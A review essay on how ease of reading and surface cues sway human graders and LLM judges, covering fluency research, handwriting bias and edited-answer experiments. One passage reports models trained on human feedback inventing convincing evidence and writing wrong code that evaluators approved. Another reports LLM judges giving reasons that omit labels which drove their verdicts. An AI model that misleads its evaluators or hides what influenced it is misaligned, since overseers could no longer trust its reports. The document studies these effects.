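*Processing Fluency in Education* (Reber and Greifeneder, 2017) sorts ease into types by its source. Perceptual fluency depends on how clearly people can see or hear something, so it varies with fonts and print contrast. Conceptual fluency depends on how well the content fits together and matches what the reader already knows. Retrieval fluency is how easily something comes to mind. These types feel much the same to readers, who can easily mistake one for another.

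The proposed process has three steps. First, a marker reading an essay in poor handwriting feels some difficulty. Because the marker is thinking about the essay's quality, the difficulty then seems to come from its content. Finally, the marker may notice that the handwriting caused the difficulty and discount the feeling, giving it less weight or none.

Schwarz and colleagues showed in 1991 how strong such a feeling can be. They asked people to recall either six or twelve occasions when they had behaved assertively. People who recalled twelve had more evidence of their assertiveness but had to work harder to find it, and they rated themselves as less assertive than people who recalled six.

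Relying on ease is reasonable if statements that are easy to process tend to be true. In *Reversing the Truth Effect*, Unkelbach proposed that people learn this link from experience, and tested the proposal with a training phase in which easier statements were more often false. Participants then judged easy statements to be less true. The training also carried over to another source of ease, since participants who had learned to distrust high-contrast print distrusted statements they had read before. How judges interpret ease therefore seems to depend on what they have learned about it.

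Fluency is defined as a feeling, so the theory can't apply unchanged to an LLM judge. The nearest substitute is perplexity, which measures how unpredictable a text is for a model rather than how it feels to read.

### Repeated statements and coloured print

Most of the evidence that ease affects judgments of truth comes from experiments on repetition. In a typical experiment, people read statements whose truth they are unlikely to know. Later they rate how true those statements and some new ones are, and they tend to rate the repeated ones as truer. Psychologists call this the illusory truth effect.

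Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, combined 366 effect sizes from 182 varied studies with 31,184 participants. Smaller, less precise studies tended to report larger effects, a common sign that researchers leave disappointing results unpublished. After correcting for this, Ye and colleagues estimated a modest effect of 0.37 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.30 to 0.44). The effect did not differ reliably between true and false statements, or between ratings on a scale and true-or-false verdicts. Earlier studies found that it persists when participants are paid for accuracy, and even when they have relevant knowledge.

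The effect depended much more on what people did when they first met a statement. These are averages across groups of studies, in standard deviations:

| First encounter with the statement | Later effect of repetition on judged truth |
|---|---|
| People read or heard it passively | 0.47 |
| People did an unrelated task with it | 0.42 |
| People judged whether it was true | 0.10 |
| It came with no sign of its truth | 0.43 |
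| It came with a sign that it was true | 0.70 |
| It came with a sign that it was false | −0.18 |

General warnings that some statements might be false made no reliable difference. Judging each statement did, even after Ye and colleagues adjusted for other features of the studies. A grader who checks claims one by one may therefore be less swayed by familiar wording than one who reads the whole answer and then forms an impression. This is an extrapolation, though, and some studies suggest that the protection fades after about two days.

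According to the referential theory, a rival to the ease-of-reading account, repetition strengthens the links between ideas in memory, and people judge truth by how coherent those links are. *Cognitive processes underlying the repetition-based truth effect* (2026) used a statistical model of response times to separate some of the possible explanations. Repetition sped up reading, biased people towards answering "true", and seemed to make them accumulate evidence for the statement faster, so ease of reading is probably only part of the effect.

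Changing the print while keeping the words the same tests ease of reading more cleanly. In *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, Reber and Schwarz (1999) asked 229 undergraduates to judge whether 32 statements, such as "Osorno is in Chile", were true. Half were about well-known cities and half about obscure ones. The statements appeared on a white background, some in blue or red, which were easy to read, and others in green, yellow or light blue, which were harder to read. Students judged the highly visible statements true more often than chance, and the fainter ones at chance level. The result became a standard demonstration of fluency, but the effect was only about 0.13 standard deviations.

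Clear print may not, on its own, make statements seem truer. Aktepe and Heck (2025), in *Revisiting the effect of discrepant perceptual fluency on truth judgments*, ran two online experiments with high-contrast and low-contrast statements. Participants read the high-contrast statements faster, so the change of colour did affect ease of reading, but they did not judge them any truer. Aktepe and Heck then combined their data with the published studies and concluded that the effect may be less robust than researchers had thought. The influence of repetition on judged truth remains well supported.

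### Long words and a fading printer

In a survey of 110 Stanford undergraduates reported in *Consequences of Erudite Vernacular Utilized Irrespective of Necessity* (Oppenheimer, 2006), 86.4% admitted to using complicated language to make an essay seem more valid or intelligent. Oppenheimer ran five experiments to test whether this works.

In the first experiment, students read an extract from an application to study English literature and decided whether to admit the writer. Some read the original, some read a version in which Oppenheimer had replaced every noun, verb and adjective with its longest synonym in Microsoft Word's thesaurus, and some read a version with a third of those replacements. Later experiments used two translations of a paragraph by Descartes, a sociology abstract with its long words shortened, and an ordinary essay that was hard to read only because of its font or the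 printer.

| Text and measure | Number of students | Easier version | Harder version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admissions essays, short or long words (admission, −7 to 7) | 71 | 0.67 | −2.1 |
| Descartes, named as the author (intelligence, 1 to 7) | 39, with the next row | 6.5 | 5.6 |
| Descartes, author not named (intelligence) | | 4.7 | 4.0 |
| Sociology abstract, short or long words (intelligence) | 85 | 4.80 | 4.26 |
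| Admissions essay, plain or awkward font (intelligence) | 51 | 4.50 | 4.04 |
| Admissions essay, normal or low toner (intelligence) | 27 | 4.0 | 5.0 |

Swapping words by rule produces clumsy prose, so the students in the first experiment may have disliked misused words rather than long ones. The experiment with the sociology abstract is fairly good evidence against this. Oppenheimer replaced words of nine letters or more with shorter ones, again by rule, and the author seemed more intelligent. If mechanical replacement spoiled the writing in the first experiment, it should have spoiled the abstract too.

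Oppenheimer overstates the evidence when he calls the penalty for needless complexity extremely robust. By the usual two-sided test, the main comparisons in the first four experiments have p-values of about 0.09, 0.06, 0.05 and 0.10. A test for a steady decline across the three versions of the admissions essays is significant, and four results in the same direction are more persuasive than any one of them. But after the first experiment, each study used a single text, and all the readers were students at one selective university.

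It is also uncertain whether the texts received lower marks because they were harder to read. Students in the first three experiments rated how hard the passage was to understand, and Oppenheimer checked whether these ratings could account for the lower marks. They did so reliably only for the admissions essays. The font experiment is a more direct test because the words were identical, but the marks differed by less than half a point on a seven-point scale.

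The toner experiment tested discounting. Oppenheimer printed the questionnaire when the department's printer was low on toner. Anyone who has used a printer would recognise the streaks and know that the applicant had not caused them. Students who read the faint copy rated the writer as more intelligent and leaned towards admission (2.0), while readers of the normal copy leaned against it (−1.8). Oppenheimer's explanation is that they overcorrected for the poor print.

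The experiment had only 27 students, so the size of that reversal means little, and the reversal is hard to reconcile with the font result. Oppenheimer had printed the instructions and rating scales in the same awkward font so that students would blame the experimenter for it, and the five students interviewed afterwards did. They knew that the font had nothing to do with the applicant, yet readers of that version gave lower ratings. Oppenheimer suggests that people discount the difficulty of reading only when its cause is obvious enough, and that how obvious it must be depends on their time and motivation. This may be right, but unless someone separately measures whether readers noticed the cause, the theory can explain a rise or a fall in marks equally well.

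### Handwriting, presentation and length in school marking

The studies of handwriting are the part of this research closest to real grading. According to Reber and Greifeneder, James reported in 1929 that essays in clear handwriting received better marks than essays that were harder to read but still legible. Studies in 1970, 1976 and 1983 found much the same. Researchers had therefore observed the bias long before the theory that now explains it was developed.

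In 2010, Greifeneder and colleagues linked the legibility bias to fluency in three experiments, summarised in the blog post *Was mom right?*. Readers again judged essays in legible handwriting more favourably. Markers might also be guessing something about the writer from the handwriting, such as whether the writer is a boy or a girl. *Towards a better understanding of the legibility bias in performance assessments* (Greifeneder, Zelt and colleagues, 2012) addresses that possibility. Drawing on both papers, Reber and Greifeneder accept that several mechanisms may contribute but think fluency is probably the most important.

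The 2010 experiments also found that legibility affected marks less when it was obvious to markers that ease of reading might influence their judgment. This is good evidence for misattribution, because a marker who thought neat writers had better ideas would have no reason to change the mark. Similarly, listeners find a statement less credible when the speaker has a foreign accent, even if the speaker is only reading out someone else's words, but they correct for this when they attend to the difficulty of understanding accents.

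Other warnings have failed. People expect to remember words in large print better than words in small print, and making them aware of the problem did not eliminate this expectation. Reber and Greifeneder suggest that the content of the warning may matter. The unsuccessful warning asked people to ignore the size of the print, whereas the successful one told markers that the feature could bias their judgment. Even a marker who accepts the warning has to guess how much to correct, and people often correct too little or too much.

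Some effects of presentation may be deliberate. In *The effect of variations in handwriting and print on evaluation of student essays*, 53 teachers marked compositions that impartial experts had already given 80%. The compositions varied in legibility, writing tool, and decoration such as colour or underlining. Teachers let features affect the mark if they thought them fair and relevant, and the effects of several such features added up. They overlooked features they thought irrelevant. A teacher who takes off marks for untidiness on principle is applying a different standard of quality, rather than mistaking difficulty in reading for bad ideas. Correcting this would require changing the marking instructions, not warning the teacher about fluency.

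The link between length and marks needs an explanation other than ease of reading, since a longer essay normally takes more effort to read. *Is a Long Essay Always a Good Essay?* (Fleckenstein et al., 2020) reports that in a large collection of essays marked by highly trained raters, longer essays earned higher marks even after adjustment for the students' proficiency in the language. This is a correlation, so the longer essays may have contained more of what the raters were looking for. In a separate experiment, trainee teachers gave less credit for length than professional raters had.

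That last result makes it hard to dismiss a preference for length as a beginner's mistake. Professional raters may have learned that length is a fair sign of ability in this kind of test, or they may have learned to rely on it because it is quick to see. A comparison with professional marks cannot show which explanation is right, because those marks are used as the standard.

### Hard fonts and careful thinking

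If easy reading makes people less critical, difficult reading might make them more careful. In 2007, Alter and colleagues gave people problems with a tempting wrong answer. In a familiar problem of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. The participants did better when the problems were in a hard-to-read font.

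The finding has not held up. In 2015, Meyer and colleagues pooled the original experiment with 16 attempts to repeat it and found no effect on the share of problems solved. One earlier attempt had found a benefit only in a selected sample. Reber and Greifeneder point to related studies that support the general idea, such as one in which people reasoned in a foreign language. But a foreign language, unlike an awkward font, changes many things besides how easy the text is to read.

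The evidence that hard-to-read fonts reduce the framing effect, in which people decide differently depending on whether the same outcomes appear as gains or losses, is similarly weak. *A hard-to-read font reduces the framing effect in a large sample* (Korn, Ries and colleagues, 2017) reports no reliable effect of fonts across four framing scenarios, although a large sample did show a reduction. The benefit, if it exists, is probably too small to be useful for making graders concentrate.

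This failure doesn't count against the handwriting results. Alter and colleagues claimed that difficulty changes how carefully people think. The handwriting results require only that markers judge an essay to be worse because it is hard to read, which they can do without thinking any more or less carefully.

### When difficult prose impresses

People who rate AI answers often reward dense, expert-sounding prose, but they should prefer simple prose if they take ease of reading as a sign of quality. Fluency alone therefore doesn't seem to explain how people grade.

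Human readers have also shown a preference for difficult prose. In *academic jibberish*, the linguist Stephen Krashen cites a 1988 study in which Nell asked undergraduates, librarians and university lecturers to rate the literary merit of passages. All three groups gave higher ratings to passages with longer words and sentences. But Nell's passages also differed in content, and good novels may simply be harder to read than bad ones. Oppenheimer, by contrast, kept the content nearly constant. Both results could be correct if readers reward the substance that often comes with difficult prose and dislike difficulty that adds nothing.

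A grader who knows little about a subject might reasonably take technical vocabulary as a sign that the writer knows more. Oppenheimer cites a 1999 study by Pennebaker and King in which students who used more long words in class assignments had higher exam grades. Long words would then help an answer by suggesting knowledge but still hurt it by making it harder to read, and the verdict would depend on which effect was stronger.

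It also matters why the grader thinks a text is difficult. Readers normally assume that writers express themselves as plainly as they can, so if a text is still hard to follow, they may conclude that the ideas are deep. Someone reading an application essay has good reason to suspect that the applicant is showing off, but someone who asks a chatbot about quantum computing probably expects a hard answer. Oppenheimer suggested that the results might reverse if people came to associate difficult text with intelligent authors. Unkelbach's training experiments suggest that this can happen, at least for judgments of truth.

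A reader's expertise changes how difficult the prose is. Oppenheimer notes that specialists read their own jargon easily and may take its absence as a sign that the writer is an outsider. The same paragraph could therefore be easy for an expert and hard for a novice, and both might approve of it for different reasons. An AI answer can combine technical vocabulary with clear headings, correct grammar and a predictable structure, so it may sound difficult but be comfortable to read.

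Experts should favour jargon more than novices do if graders reward it because it is familiar to them, but less if graders reward it as a sign of knowledge they cannot check. A study that reports only the average grader's preference for complex answers can't be used to distinguish between these explanations.

### Whether comparison makes ease count for more

Ease of reading might be hard to evaluate from one essay alone. A reader can tell that the essay is hard to read, but may not know whether it is unusually hard. Forster, Gerger and Leder (2015), in *Everything's Relative?*, tested this idea with 96 simple drawings of everyday objects, some clear and some overlaid with visual noise. In one experiment, 64 people saw either only clear drawings or only noisy ones. In another, 33 people saw a mix of both. Everyone saw one drawing at a time and rated how easy it was to perceive and how much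 they liked it, on scales from 1 to 7.

| | Ease, clear drawings | Ease, noisy drawings | Liking, clear drawings | Liking, noisy drawings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each person saw one kind | 6.2 | 5.3 | 3.8 | 3.9 |
| Each person saw both kinds | 6.7 | 5.2 | 4.3 | 3.2 |

People who saw only clear drawings found them easier to perceive than people who saw only noisy ones did, but did not like them any more. People who saw both kinds liked the clear drawings about a point more. Forster and colleagues conclude that people feel ease with or without a comparison, but that it affects liking only when they can compare. The difference in felt ease was also larger when people saw both kinds, so comparison may have strengthened the feeling as well as its effect on liking. The two experiments used different and fairly small groups. Also, a noisy drawing might look like a bad copy next to a clear one,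 and people could dislike it for that reason rather than because it is harder to perceive.

The evidence is mixed on whether print contrast and repetition must vary from statement to statement to affect judged truth. In 2008, Hansen, Dechêne and Wänke found that print contrast affected judged truth mainly when it differed from the contrast of the statements just before. Aktepe and Heck tested this directly and found that sudden switches in contrast had no more effect than contrast itself. For repetition, a 2009 study by Dechêne and colleagues found that repeated statements seemed truer only when they were mixed with new ones. The meta-analysis by Ye and colleagues is inconclusive on this question. The average effect was 0.38 when each participant judged both repeated and new statements and 0.17 when separate groups judged them, but the lower figure is based on five effect sizes and has a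 confidence interval from −0.28 to 0.61.

In all of these studies, people saw items one after another. Pairwise grading puts two answers on the same screen, which should make a difference in ease of reading at least as noticeable, but could also make its cause more noticeable. A marker who sees a neat essay beside a messy one can tell that the handwriting makes one easier to read, and may discount that ease. In the scoring model, a stronger sense of contrast would raise b, the weight on the cue. Discounting would lower b, and overcorrection of the kind Oppenheimer reported would make it negative.

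Forster and colleagues looked for signs of discounting in their mixed series and found none, but liking a drawing is a matter of taste, so people have little reason to correct themselves. When one typed answer reads more smoothly than another, handwriting can't be the reason, and a grader may not be able to tell whether the writer understood the subject better or only phrased it better. Discounting depends on telling those apart, so it will probably reduce the effect of smooth wording on graders less than it reduces the effect of neat handwriting on teachers.

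## Experiments that add a cue to an answer

The method used in the essay experiments, where markers graded people's writing, also works for AI answers. An experimenter changes an answer's tone, length or label, keeps the substance the same, and asks judges to grade both versions. If the verdict changes and nothing else differed between the versions, the cue probably caused the change.

Some experimenters compare the judge's scores for each version. Others edit the losing answer in a pair and report the flip rate, the share of verdicts that reverse. Flip rates are hard to compare between studies because they depend on how close the two answers were before the edit. If a cue adds 0.5 to an answer's total in the scoring model, it raises that answer's chance of beating an equally good one from 50% to 62%. If the other answer leads by 3, the same cue raises that chance only from 5% to 8%. Judges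 also sometimes reverse a verdict when they see exactly the same pair again, so a flip rate means little without a count of these chance reversals.

### What else an edit can change

The main weakness of the method is that rewriting an answer can change its content. How serious this is depends on the kind of edit:

| Edit | What can change besides the cue |
|---|---|
| Attach a label, such as "written by an expert" | Nothing in the text, though the judge may take the label as evidence |
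| Add a fixed sentence | A little content, if the sentence makes a claim |
| Reorder or cut a phrase | Emphasis, and some content if the phrase goes |
| Have an LLM rewrite the answer | Detail, clarity and sometimes facts |
| Have an LLM write a new answer in another tone | Almost anything |

According to *Justice or Prejudice?* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2024), an edit should leave the answer as correct as before and keep its meaning as far as possible, but it must also be big enough to notice. These requirements are in tension. In one of the paper's examples, an LLM lengthens one of two correct calculations of a dot product. The longer version may be better, as in LMSYS's example of a step-by-step explanation, so a judge who prefers it isn't necessarily biased.

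### Confident answers and missed errors

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, used the riskiest of these methods but partly compensated by checking the answers themselves. Five LLMs wrote news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. A hidden instruction told the model to sound either authoritative and persuasive or cautious and uncertain. Other instructions called for either technical language and long words or short words that would suit a child. There were 1,500 answers in total, including those written without a special instruction.

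One group of crowd workers marked the errors in each answer, a second rated its overall quality and a third rated how assertive and complex it was. None of them saw the hidden instructions. The researchers marked 300 answers themselves to estimate the true error rates. These are the shares of answers with each kind of error, leaving out answers that refused the request:

| Style of answer | Factual error: crowd | Factual error: researchers | Inconsistent with the request: crowd | Inconsistent with the request: researchers |
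|---|---|---|---|---|
| No special instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% | 5.0% | 15.2% |
| Hesitant | 7.1% | 12.5% | 8.5% | 14.6% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 2.6% | 19.3% |
| Simple | 5.1% | 25.0% | 4.1% | 16.7% |
| Complex | 4.4% | 18.6% | 2.4% | 10.2% |

The researchers found factual errors in assertive answers about eleven times as often as the crowd workers did, but less than twice as often in hesitant answers. The crowd workers' instructions were to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google, so they could have caught many of the errors they missed. Perhaps they saw less reason to check assertive answers.

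Besides sounding less certain, the hesitant answers tended to be shorter and to make fewer claims, and the share that refused the request rose from 3.5% to 24%. When asked how to make sloe gin, one model gave a recipe if the hidden instruction called for assertiveness. If the instruction called for hesitancy, the model claimed to know little about sloe gin and described ordinary gin instead.

The researchers' marking allows for differences in the number of errors, but not in how easy the errors were to spot. It also covered only about 60 answers in each style, so each of their percentages is based on about 15 errors or fewer. The crowd's percentages come from more answers, and they fall as the tone becomes more confident, while the researchers' rise. The direction of the effect is therefore fairly convincing, but its size is uncertain.

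Complex language did not hide factual errors in this way. Crowd workers reported errors at similar rates in simple and complex answers, and the researchers found fewer factual errors in the complex ones. Raters still gave complex answers slightly higher scores for overall quality, as they did assertive ones. Technical vocabulary may improve a reader's general impression without making individual claims seem more accurate.

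### Which errors the overall score reflects

In an earlier experiment in the same paper, Hosking and colleagues tested which errors affect an answer's overall score. Crowd workers saw two answers at a time, as in pairwise grading, but instead of choosing between them, they scored each from 1 to 5 by whatever standards they thought important. Other workers marked ten types of error in the same 900 answers.

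The researchers then predicted the scores from the errors with a lasso regression, which sets the weights of weak predictors to zero. Six types of error kept a nonzero weight. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the score most, while factual errors and inconsistencies with the request lowered it much less. The four types with zero weight each appeared in under 1% of answers, so the experiment provides little evidence about their effect.

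Hosking and colleagues conclude that overall scores under-represent factual accuracy. But part of accuracy's low weight could come from how they measured it. Crowd workers marked the errors, and in the later experiment they missed most of the factual ones. A regression underestimates the importance of an error that is measured badly. Refusals are easy to spot, and the workers agreed on them more closely than on factual errors (0.94 versus 0.64, where 1 is perfect agreement).

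It is therefore unclear whether raters cared little about factual accuracy or failed to notice errors. The result is much the same for a developer who trains on the scores, because an error nobody notices can't lower a score. But the difference matters for evaluability, because making facts easier to check would help only raters who care about accuracy.

Raters also let a general impression affect specific marks. Some pairs included an answer to a different request as an attention check. The instructions were to judge facts regardless of the request, but raters marked more factual errors in these answers, even though they were irrelevant rather than less factual. Raters who had to check for particular errors before giving an overall score reflected those errors more closely in the score than raters who had no checklist.

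### Wrong answers that are hard to check

If people fall back on cues when they can't check an answer, they should be easy to mislead on hard tasks with little time. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave people two such tasks in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is training on people's grades. In the first task, 35 experienced readers saw a question about a passage, two possible answers, and an LLM's choice between them with its argument. They had three minutes to decide which answer was right, but the passage was about 5,000 tokens long, far more than most people can read in that time. In the second task, ten engineering and computer science students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it on their own test cases.

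Both groups judged an LLM's work from before and after training. For the reading task, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on Arena votes and the other on people's evaluations of similar arguments. For the programming task, they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests.

| Task and source of the reward | Mistaken verdicts, before and after training | Wrong answers approved, before and after training |
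|---|---|---|
| Reading, Arena votes | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Reading, evaluations of arguments | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Programming, easiest tests | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

The last column covers only questions that the LLM got wrong both before and after training. Training made people approve more answers in all three cases, although it barely changed how many were right. The evaluators earned more for correct verdicts, and their effort did not drop after training. They still used the full three minutes, and spent slightly longer on the programs.

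On the reading task, the untrained LLM sometimes began by defending one option and ended by defending the other. The trained LLM kept to a single line of argument and invented more convincing evidence, including statistics that one evaluator cited as a reason to agree.

After training, the wrong programs had more tangled logic and were harder to read, yet people approved them more often, which processing fluency does not predict. Wen and colleagues think that evaluators gave up trying to follow the code and relied on their own simple tests, which the programs passed. The difficulty therefore seems to have helped these programs by pushing people towards an easier check.

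The experiment tests evaluability only indirectly. Everyone had the same time limit, so it can't show whether people given an hour to read the passage would have relied less on a convincing argument. Training also changed the evidence, logic and wording together, so the result can't be attributed to any single cue.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll raise a more serious objection in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*. They found that the reward models for the reading task never received the passage, so they could reward only how convincing an argument sounded. The LLM received so little of the passage during training that 86–88% of the questions were unanswerable. When Chandna and colleagues corrected both faults for the Arena reward and switched to a newer LLM, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. With the newer LLM and the original faults, accuracy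 stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose.

This undermines the claim that ordinary training on human grades makes LLMs misleading. It is a weaker objection to the measurements of people, which Chandna and colleagues did not repeat. Evaluators given three minutes approved many wrong answers, and more of them when the arguments were more convincing. The faulty reward models even help illustrate this, since a judge that never sees the passage can rely only on the argument.

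### Padding, fake citations and spelling mistakes

Experiments on LLM judges can be much larger, because one LLM can edit the answers and another can grade them. CALM, an early system of this kind built by Ye and colleagues, tested six LLMs for 12 biases. In most tests, the judge chose between two answers before and after an edit, and the researchers counted how often the choice stayed the same. To test for deference to authority, they had an LLM invent a plausible book and cite it in the weaker answer. Other edits lengthened an answer or gave it a cheerful or frustrated tone. Most edits had little effect on the better models, but some still clearly biased them. The models date from 2024, so CALM is now mainly of interest for its method.

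Lai, Ou and colleagues (2026) automated the search for biases in *BiasScope*. They had an LLM propose biases that a judge might have, such as a preference for novelty, and rewrite the wrong answer in each pair to exploit them. Across seven small judges, this raised the average error rate by 6.9 percentage points. They report that neither added length nor changes to the answer itself explains the effect. But they kept only the biases that raised a judge's error rate on a set of test questions, then averaged the increase on the same questions. This made a positive average almost certain, and the figure probably overstates how much the same edits would raise the error rate on new questions.

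Walsh and Ivan (2026), in *Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?*, made simpler edits and found smaller effects. They tested their company's system for marking short answers about how to handle difficult situations. One question describes two friends who clash over how to run a group project, and asks how they could have worked better with the group. An LLM looks for particular behaviours, such as a suggestion for resolving the conflict, and a statistical formula turns its findings into a score from 1 to 5. The researchers added text to 545 answers and marked them again:

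| Added text | Average length in words | Average score | Effect in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.0 | 3.11 | |
| A second copy of the whole answer | 107.4 | 2.82 | −0.24 |
| A sentence naming the skill being tested | 61.6 | 3.09 | −0.01 |
| A summary of the situation | 95.7 | 3.12 | 0.01 |
| A stock phrase about being respectful and non-judgmental | 66.0 | 3.28 | 0.16 |

Padding that made answers 77% longer had no effect on the score, and repeating the whole answer lowered it. In an older automated system without an LLM, duplicating answers in the same way raised scores by almost a point on a scale from 1 to 6. The stock phrase raised scores slightly, but being respectful is arguably part of a good answer to these questions.

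These results differ from those of the relevance experiment in *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores*, where length did affect the verdict. This may be because the marking system checks for specific behaviours, which an extra sentence usually doesn't contain, or because it used newer models, from the GPT-5 series. Separating these explanations would require giving the same models the same padded answers and asking for a general verdict.

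Spelling mistakes had little effect on the LLM's scores until the text was almost unreadable. When Walsh and Ivan randomly changed 30% of the characters, the average score fell by about 0.1 standard deviations. At 40%, it fell by 0.7. Teachers give lower marks for untidy handwriting, so people would probably react to misspellings much sooner, but the researchers did not ask people to mark the edited answers. If people do react sooner, the LLM would be free of at least one human bias, because garbled spelling makes reading hard for people well before it stops an LLM from recovering the meaning.

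### A phrase that judges like whether or not it is needed

A judge who rewards a feature only where it helps may simply have good taste. In *Not X, but When*, Peng, Jing and colleagues (2026) tested whether judges do this with the Mandarin equivalent of "not X, but Y", which AI writing in Mandarin overuses much as AI writing in English does. Five commercial models used the phrase 2.5 to 9.2 times as densely as a sample of human writing.

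The phrase is useful when the reader has reason to believe X. For example, someone whose computer is still slow after a processor upgrade would benefit from learning that the bottleneck is the disk and not the processor. The denial adds nothing if nobody has mentioned the processor. Of 307 uses in AI answers, 46% were useful by this standard, 24% denied something that nothing in the context had suggested, and 28% repeated a correction the answer had already made.

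Peng and colleagues compared each original answer with two edited versions, one that reversed the order to "Y, not X" and one that kept only Y. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1-sol chose between the versions. A score of 0 means a strong preference for the edited answer, 0.5 means a tie and 1 means a strong preference for the original.

When nothing had suggested X, Claude Sonnet 5.5 averaged 0.630 in favour of the original against the version that kept only Y, about halfway between a tie and a slight preference. Against the reversed version, it averaged 0.563. GPT-6.1-sol averaged 0.519 and 0.517 in the same comparisons, barely above a tie. The comparison with the reversed version is cleaner because cutting the denial also removes some content.

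The averages were almost the same whether or not the denial was useful. For example, Claude Sonnet 5.5 favoured the original over the version that kept only Y by 0.632 when the denial was useful and by 0.630 when nothing had suggested X. A judge that valued the denial for what it does should have preferred it more when it was useful. This similarity is better evidence of a surface preference than a high average, which could mean that the denial usually improves the answer.

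Claude Sonnet 5.5 also labelled which uses were useful, though the researchers audited its labels. Two trained people labelled 100 of the uses and agreed on the broad category for only 77. Labelling errors would blur any real difference between useful and needless uses, so the study could have missed some sensitivity to context. Peng and colleagues did not test human readers, who may dislike the phrase because they have seen it so often. If so, the phrase would shift their judgments and those of LLM judges in opposite directions.

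### Labels on identical texts

In *The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026), six LLM judges compared 100 pairs of answers to factual questions and 100 pairs of short creative texts. A sentence after each pair stated, for instance, that the first answer dated from 2025 and the second from 1950. The researchers then swapped the labels, left the texts unchanged, and asked again.

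They measured how much more often the judge chose the first answer when it carried the favoured label. These are the results for creative writing, in percentage points:

| Judge | 2025 over 1950 | Human author over LLM | Educated author over uneducated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 16 | 16 | 8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 9 | 7 | 19 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 31 | 45 | 35 |
| Qwen3 235B | 29 | 25 | 74 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 71 | 25 | 65 |
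| Llama 3 70B | 14 | 11 | 46 |

All six judges favoured newer text, human authors and educated authors, but by very different amounts. Labels for the author's gender had small effects in both directions. On factual questions, GPT-4o also favoured an answer attributed to an expert over one attributed to an unknown source by 18 points.

A label attributing a factual answer to an expert can be fair evidence about the answer, and so can a recent date, since an explanation from 1950 may be outdated. A judge might also assume that whoever wrote the prompt included the labels for a reason. These reasons for using the labels are weaker for creative writing, because the judge can read the whole text and its date is little evidence of its quality. Yet the average effect across labels was larger for creative writing (23 points) than for factual questions (18 points).

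Evaluability predicts that difference if literary quality is harder to judge than the quality of an explanation. The difference could also arise because the creative texts were closer in quality, since a label of fixed weight changes more verdicts when the pair is close, as with flip rates. The judges are older models, and the results may not hold for current ones.

### Whether people and models move the same way

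Few experiments give people and LLM judges the same edited answers. The best-known is *Humans or LLMs as the Judge?* (2024), by Chen, Chen and colleagues. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) write in *Faithful or Fabricated?* that it revealed a tendency to overlook misinformation and to favour answers with signs of authority or attractive formatting. Ye and colleagues cite the 2024 study as evidence that fabricated citations disrupt LLMs' verdicts.

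If a fake citation sways both human and LLM judges, they share a heuristic in the weakest sense, though perhaps for different reasons. A person could look up the cited source but doesn't, while an LLM judge without a search tool can't.

The evidence is mixed on whether people mark down answers that express uncertainty. Tapwal and colleagues cite a study by Lee and colleagues in which LLM judges marked down expressions of uncertainty and people did not. But in the experiment by Hosking and colleagues, people gave hesitant answers the lowest quality scores. Both results could be right, because the hesitant answers in that experiment also contained less information, and people may have disliked that more than the tone. A judge could also easily miss errors in confident answers without marking down correct answers for admitting doubt, or the reverse.

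| Cue | People | LLM judges | Same direction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Give longer answers higher scores until they become repetitive, but this is only a correlation | Reward length when judging relevance, but not when looking for specific behaviours | Sometimes |
| Confidence | Miss more errors in assertive answers, but may not mark down doubt | Mark down expressions of doubt | Uncertain |
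| Citations | Appear to be swayed by signs of authority | Give in to invented sources | Probably |
| Formatting | Appear to favour attractive answers | Appear to favour attractive answers | Probably |
| Source labels | Did not take part in the label-swapping experiment | Favour human, expert and recent sources | Unknown |

The entries for citations and formatting rest mainly on one study from 2024, so they are the most likely to be out of date. Length has the most evidence, but the human result comes from answers that also differed in many other ways. Hosking and colleagues compared short and long answers as the models wrote them, whereas Walsh and Ivan added empty text to existing answers. People might also ignore padding if it were as obvious as a second copy of the whole answer.

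### Reasons that leave out the cue

A judge can follow a cue without mentioning it. Marioriyad and colleagues asked for a brief reason with every verdict and counted how often the reasons mentioned the label. For creative writing, Claude 3 Haiku never mentioned the dates, although swapping them moved its choices by 71 points. On factual questions, Gemma 3 and Qwen3 mentioned the date in 46% and 57% of their reasons, but it still influenced their choices.

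A judge can also mention a label that barely affects its choice. On factual questions, Qwen3 mentioned the author's ethnicity in 46% of its reasons, yet swapping that label changed its choices by only 3 points. A developer who checked for bias by reading the reasons would miss most of the judges' reliance on dates and suspect a reliance on ethnicity that hardly existed.

Tapwal and colleagues propose a standard that covers verdicts and reasons together. A judge is cue-invariant if, for the same texts, the label makes no difference:

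P(verdict | texts, label) = P(verdict | texts)

The same must hold for measurable features of the explanation, such as whether its language matches the label. The researchers showed LLM judges pairs of summaries with no labels, true labels, swapped labels or a meaningless official-looking badge. False labels and meaningless badges substantially affected the judges' verdicts and explanations. The researchers also compared explanations in cases where a false label left the verdict unchanged, to see whether the label had still altered the justification.

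People also leave out cues that influenced them when they explain their choices. In an experiment that Nisbett and Wilson described in 1977, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied its influence when asked. Hosking and colleagues' crowd workers who marked irrelevant answers as factually wrong probably did something similar, because they named a fault that didn't explain their dislike. Hosking and colleagues doubt that asking graders to justify their choices would fully reveal their biases.

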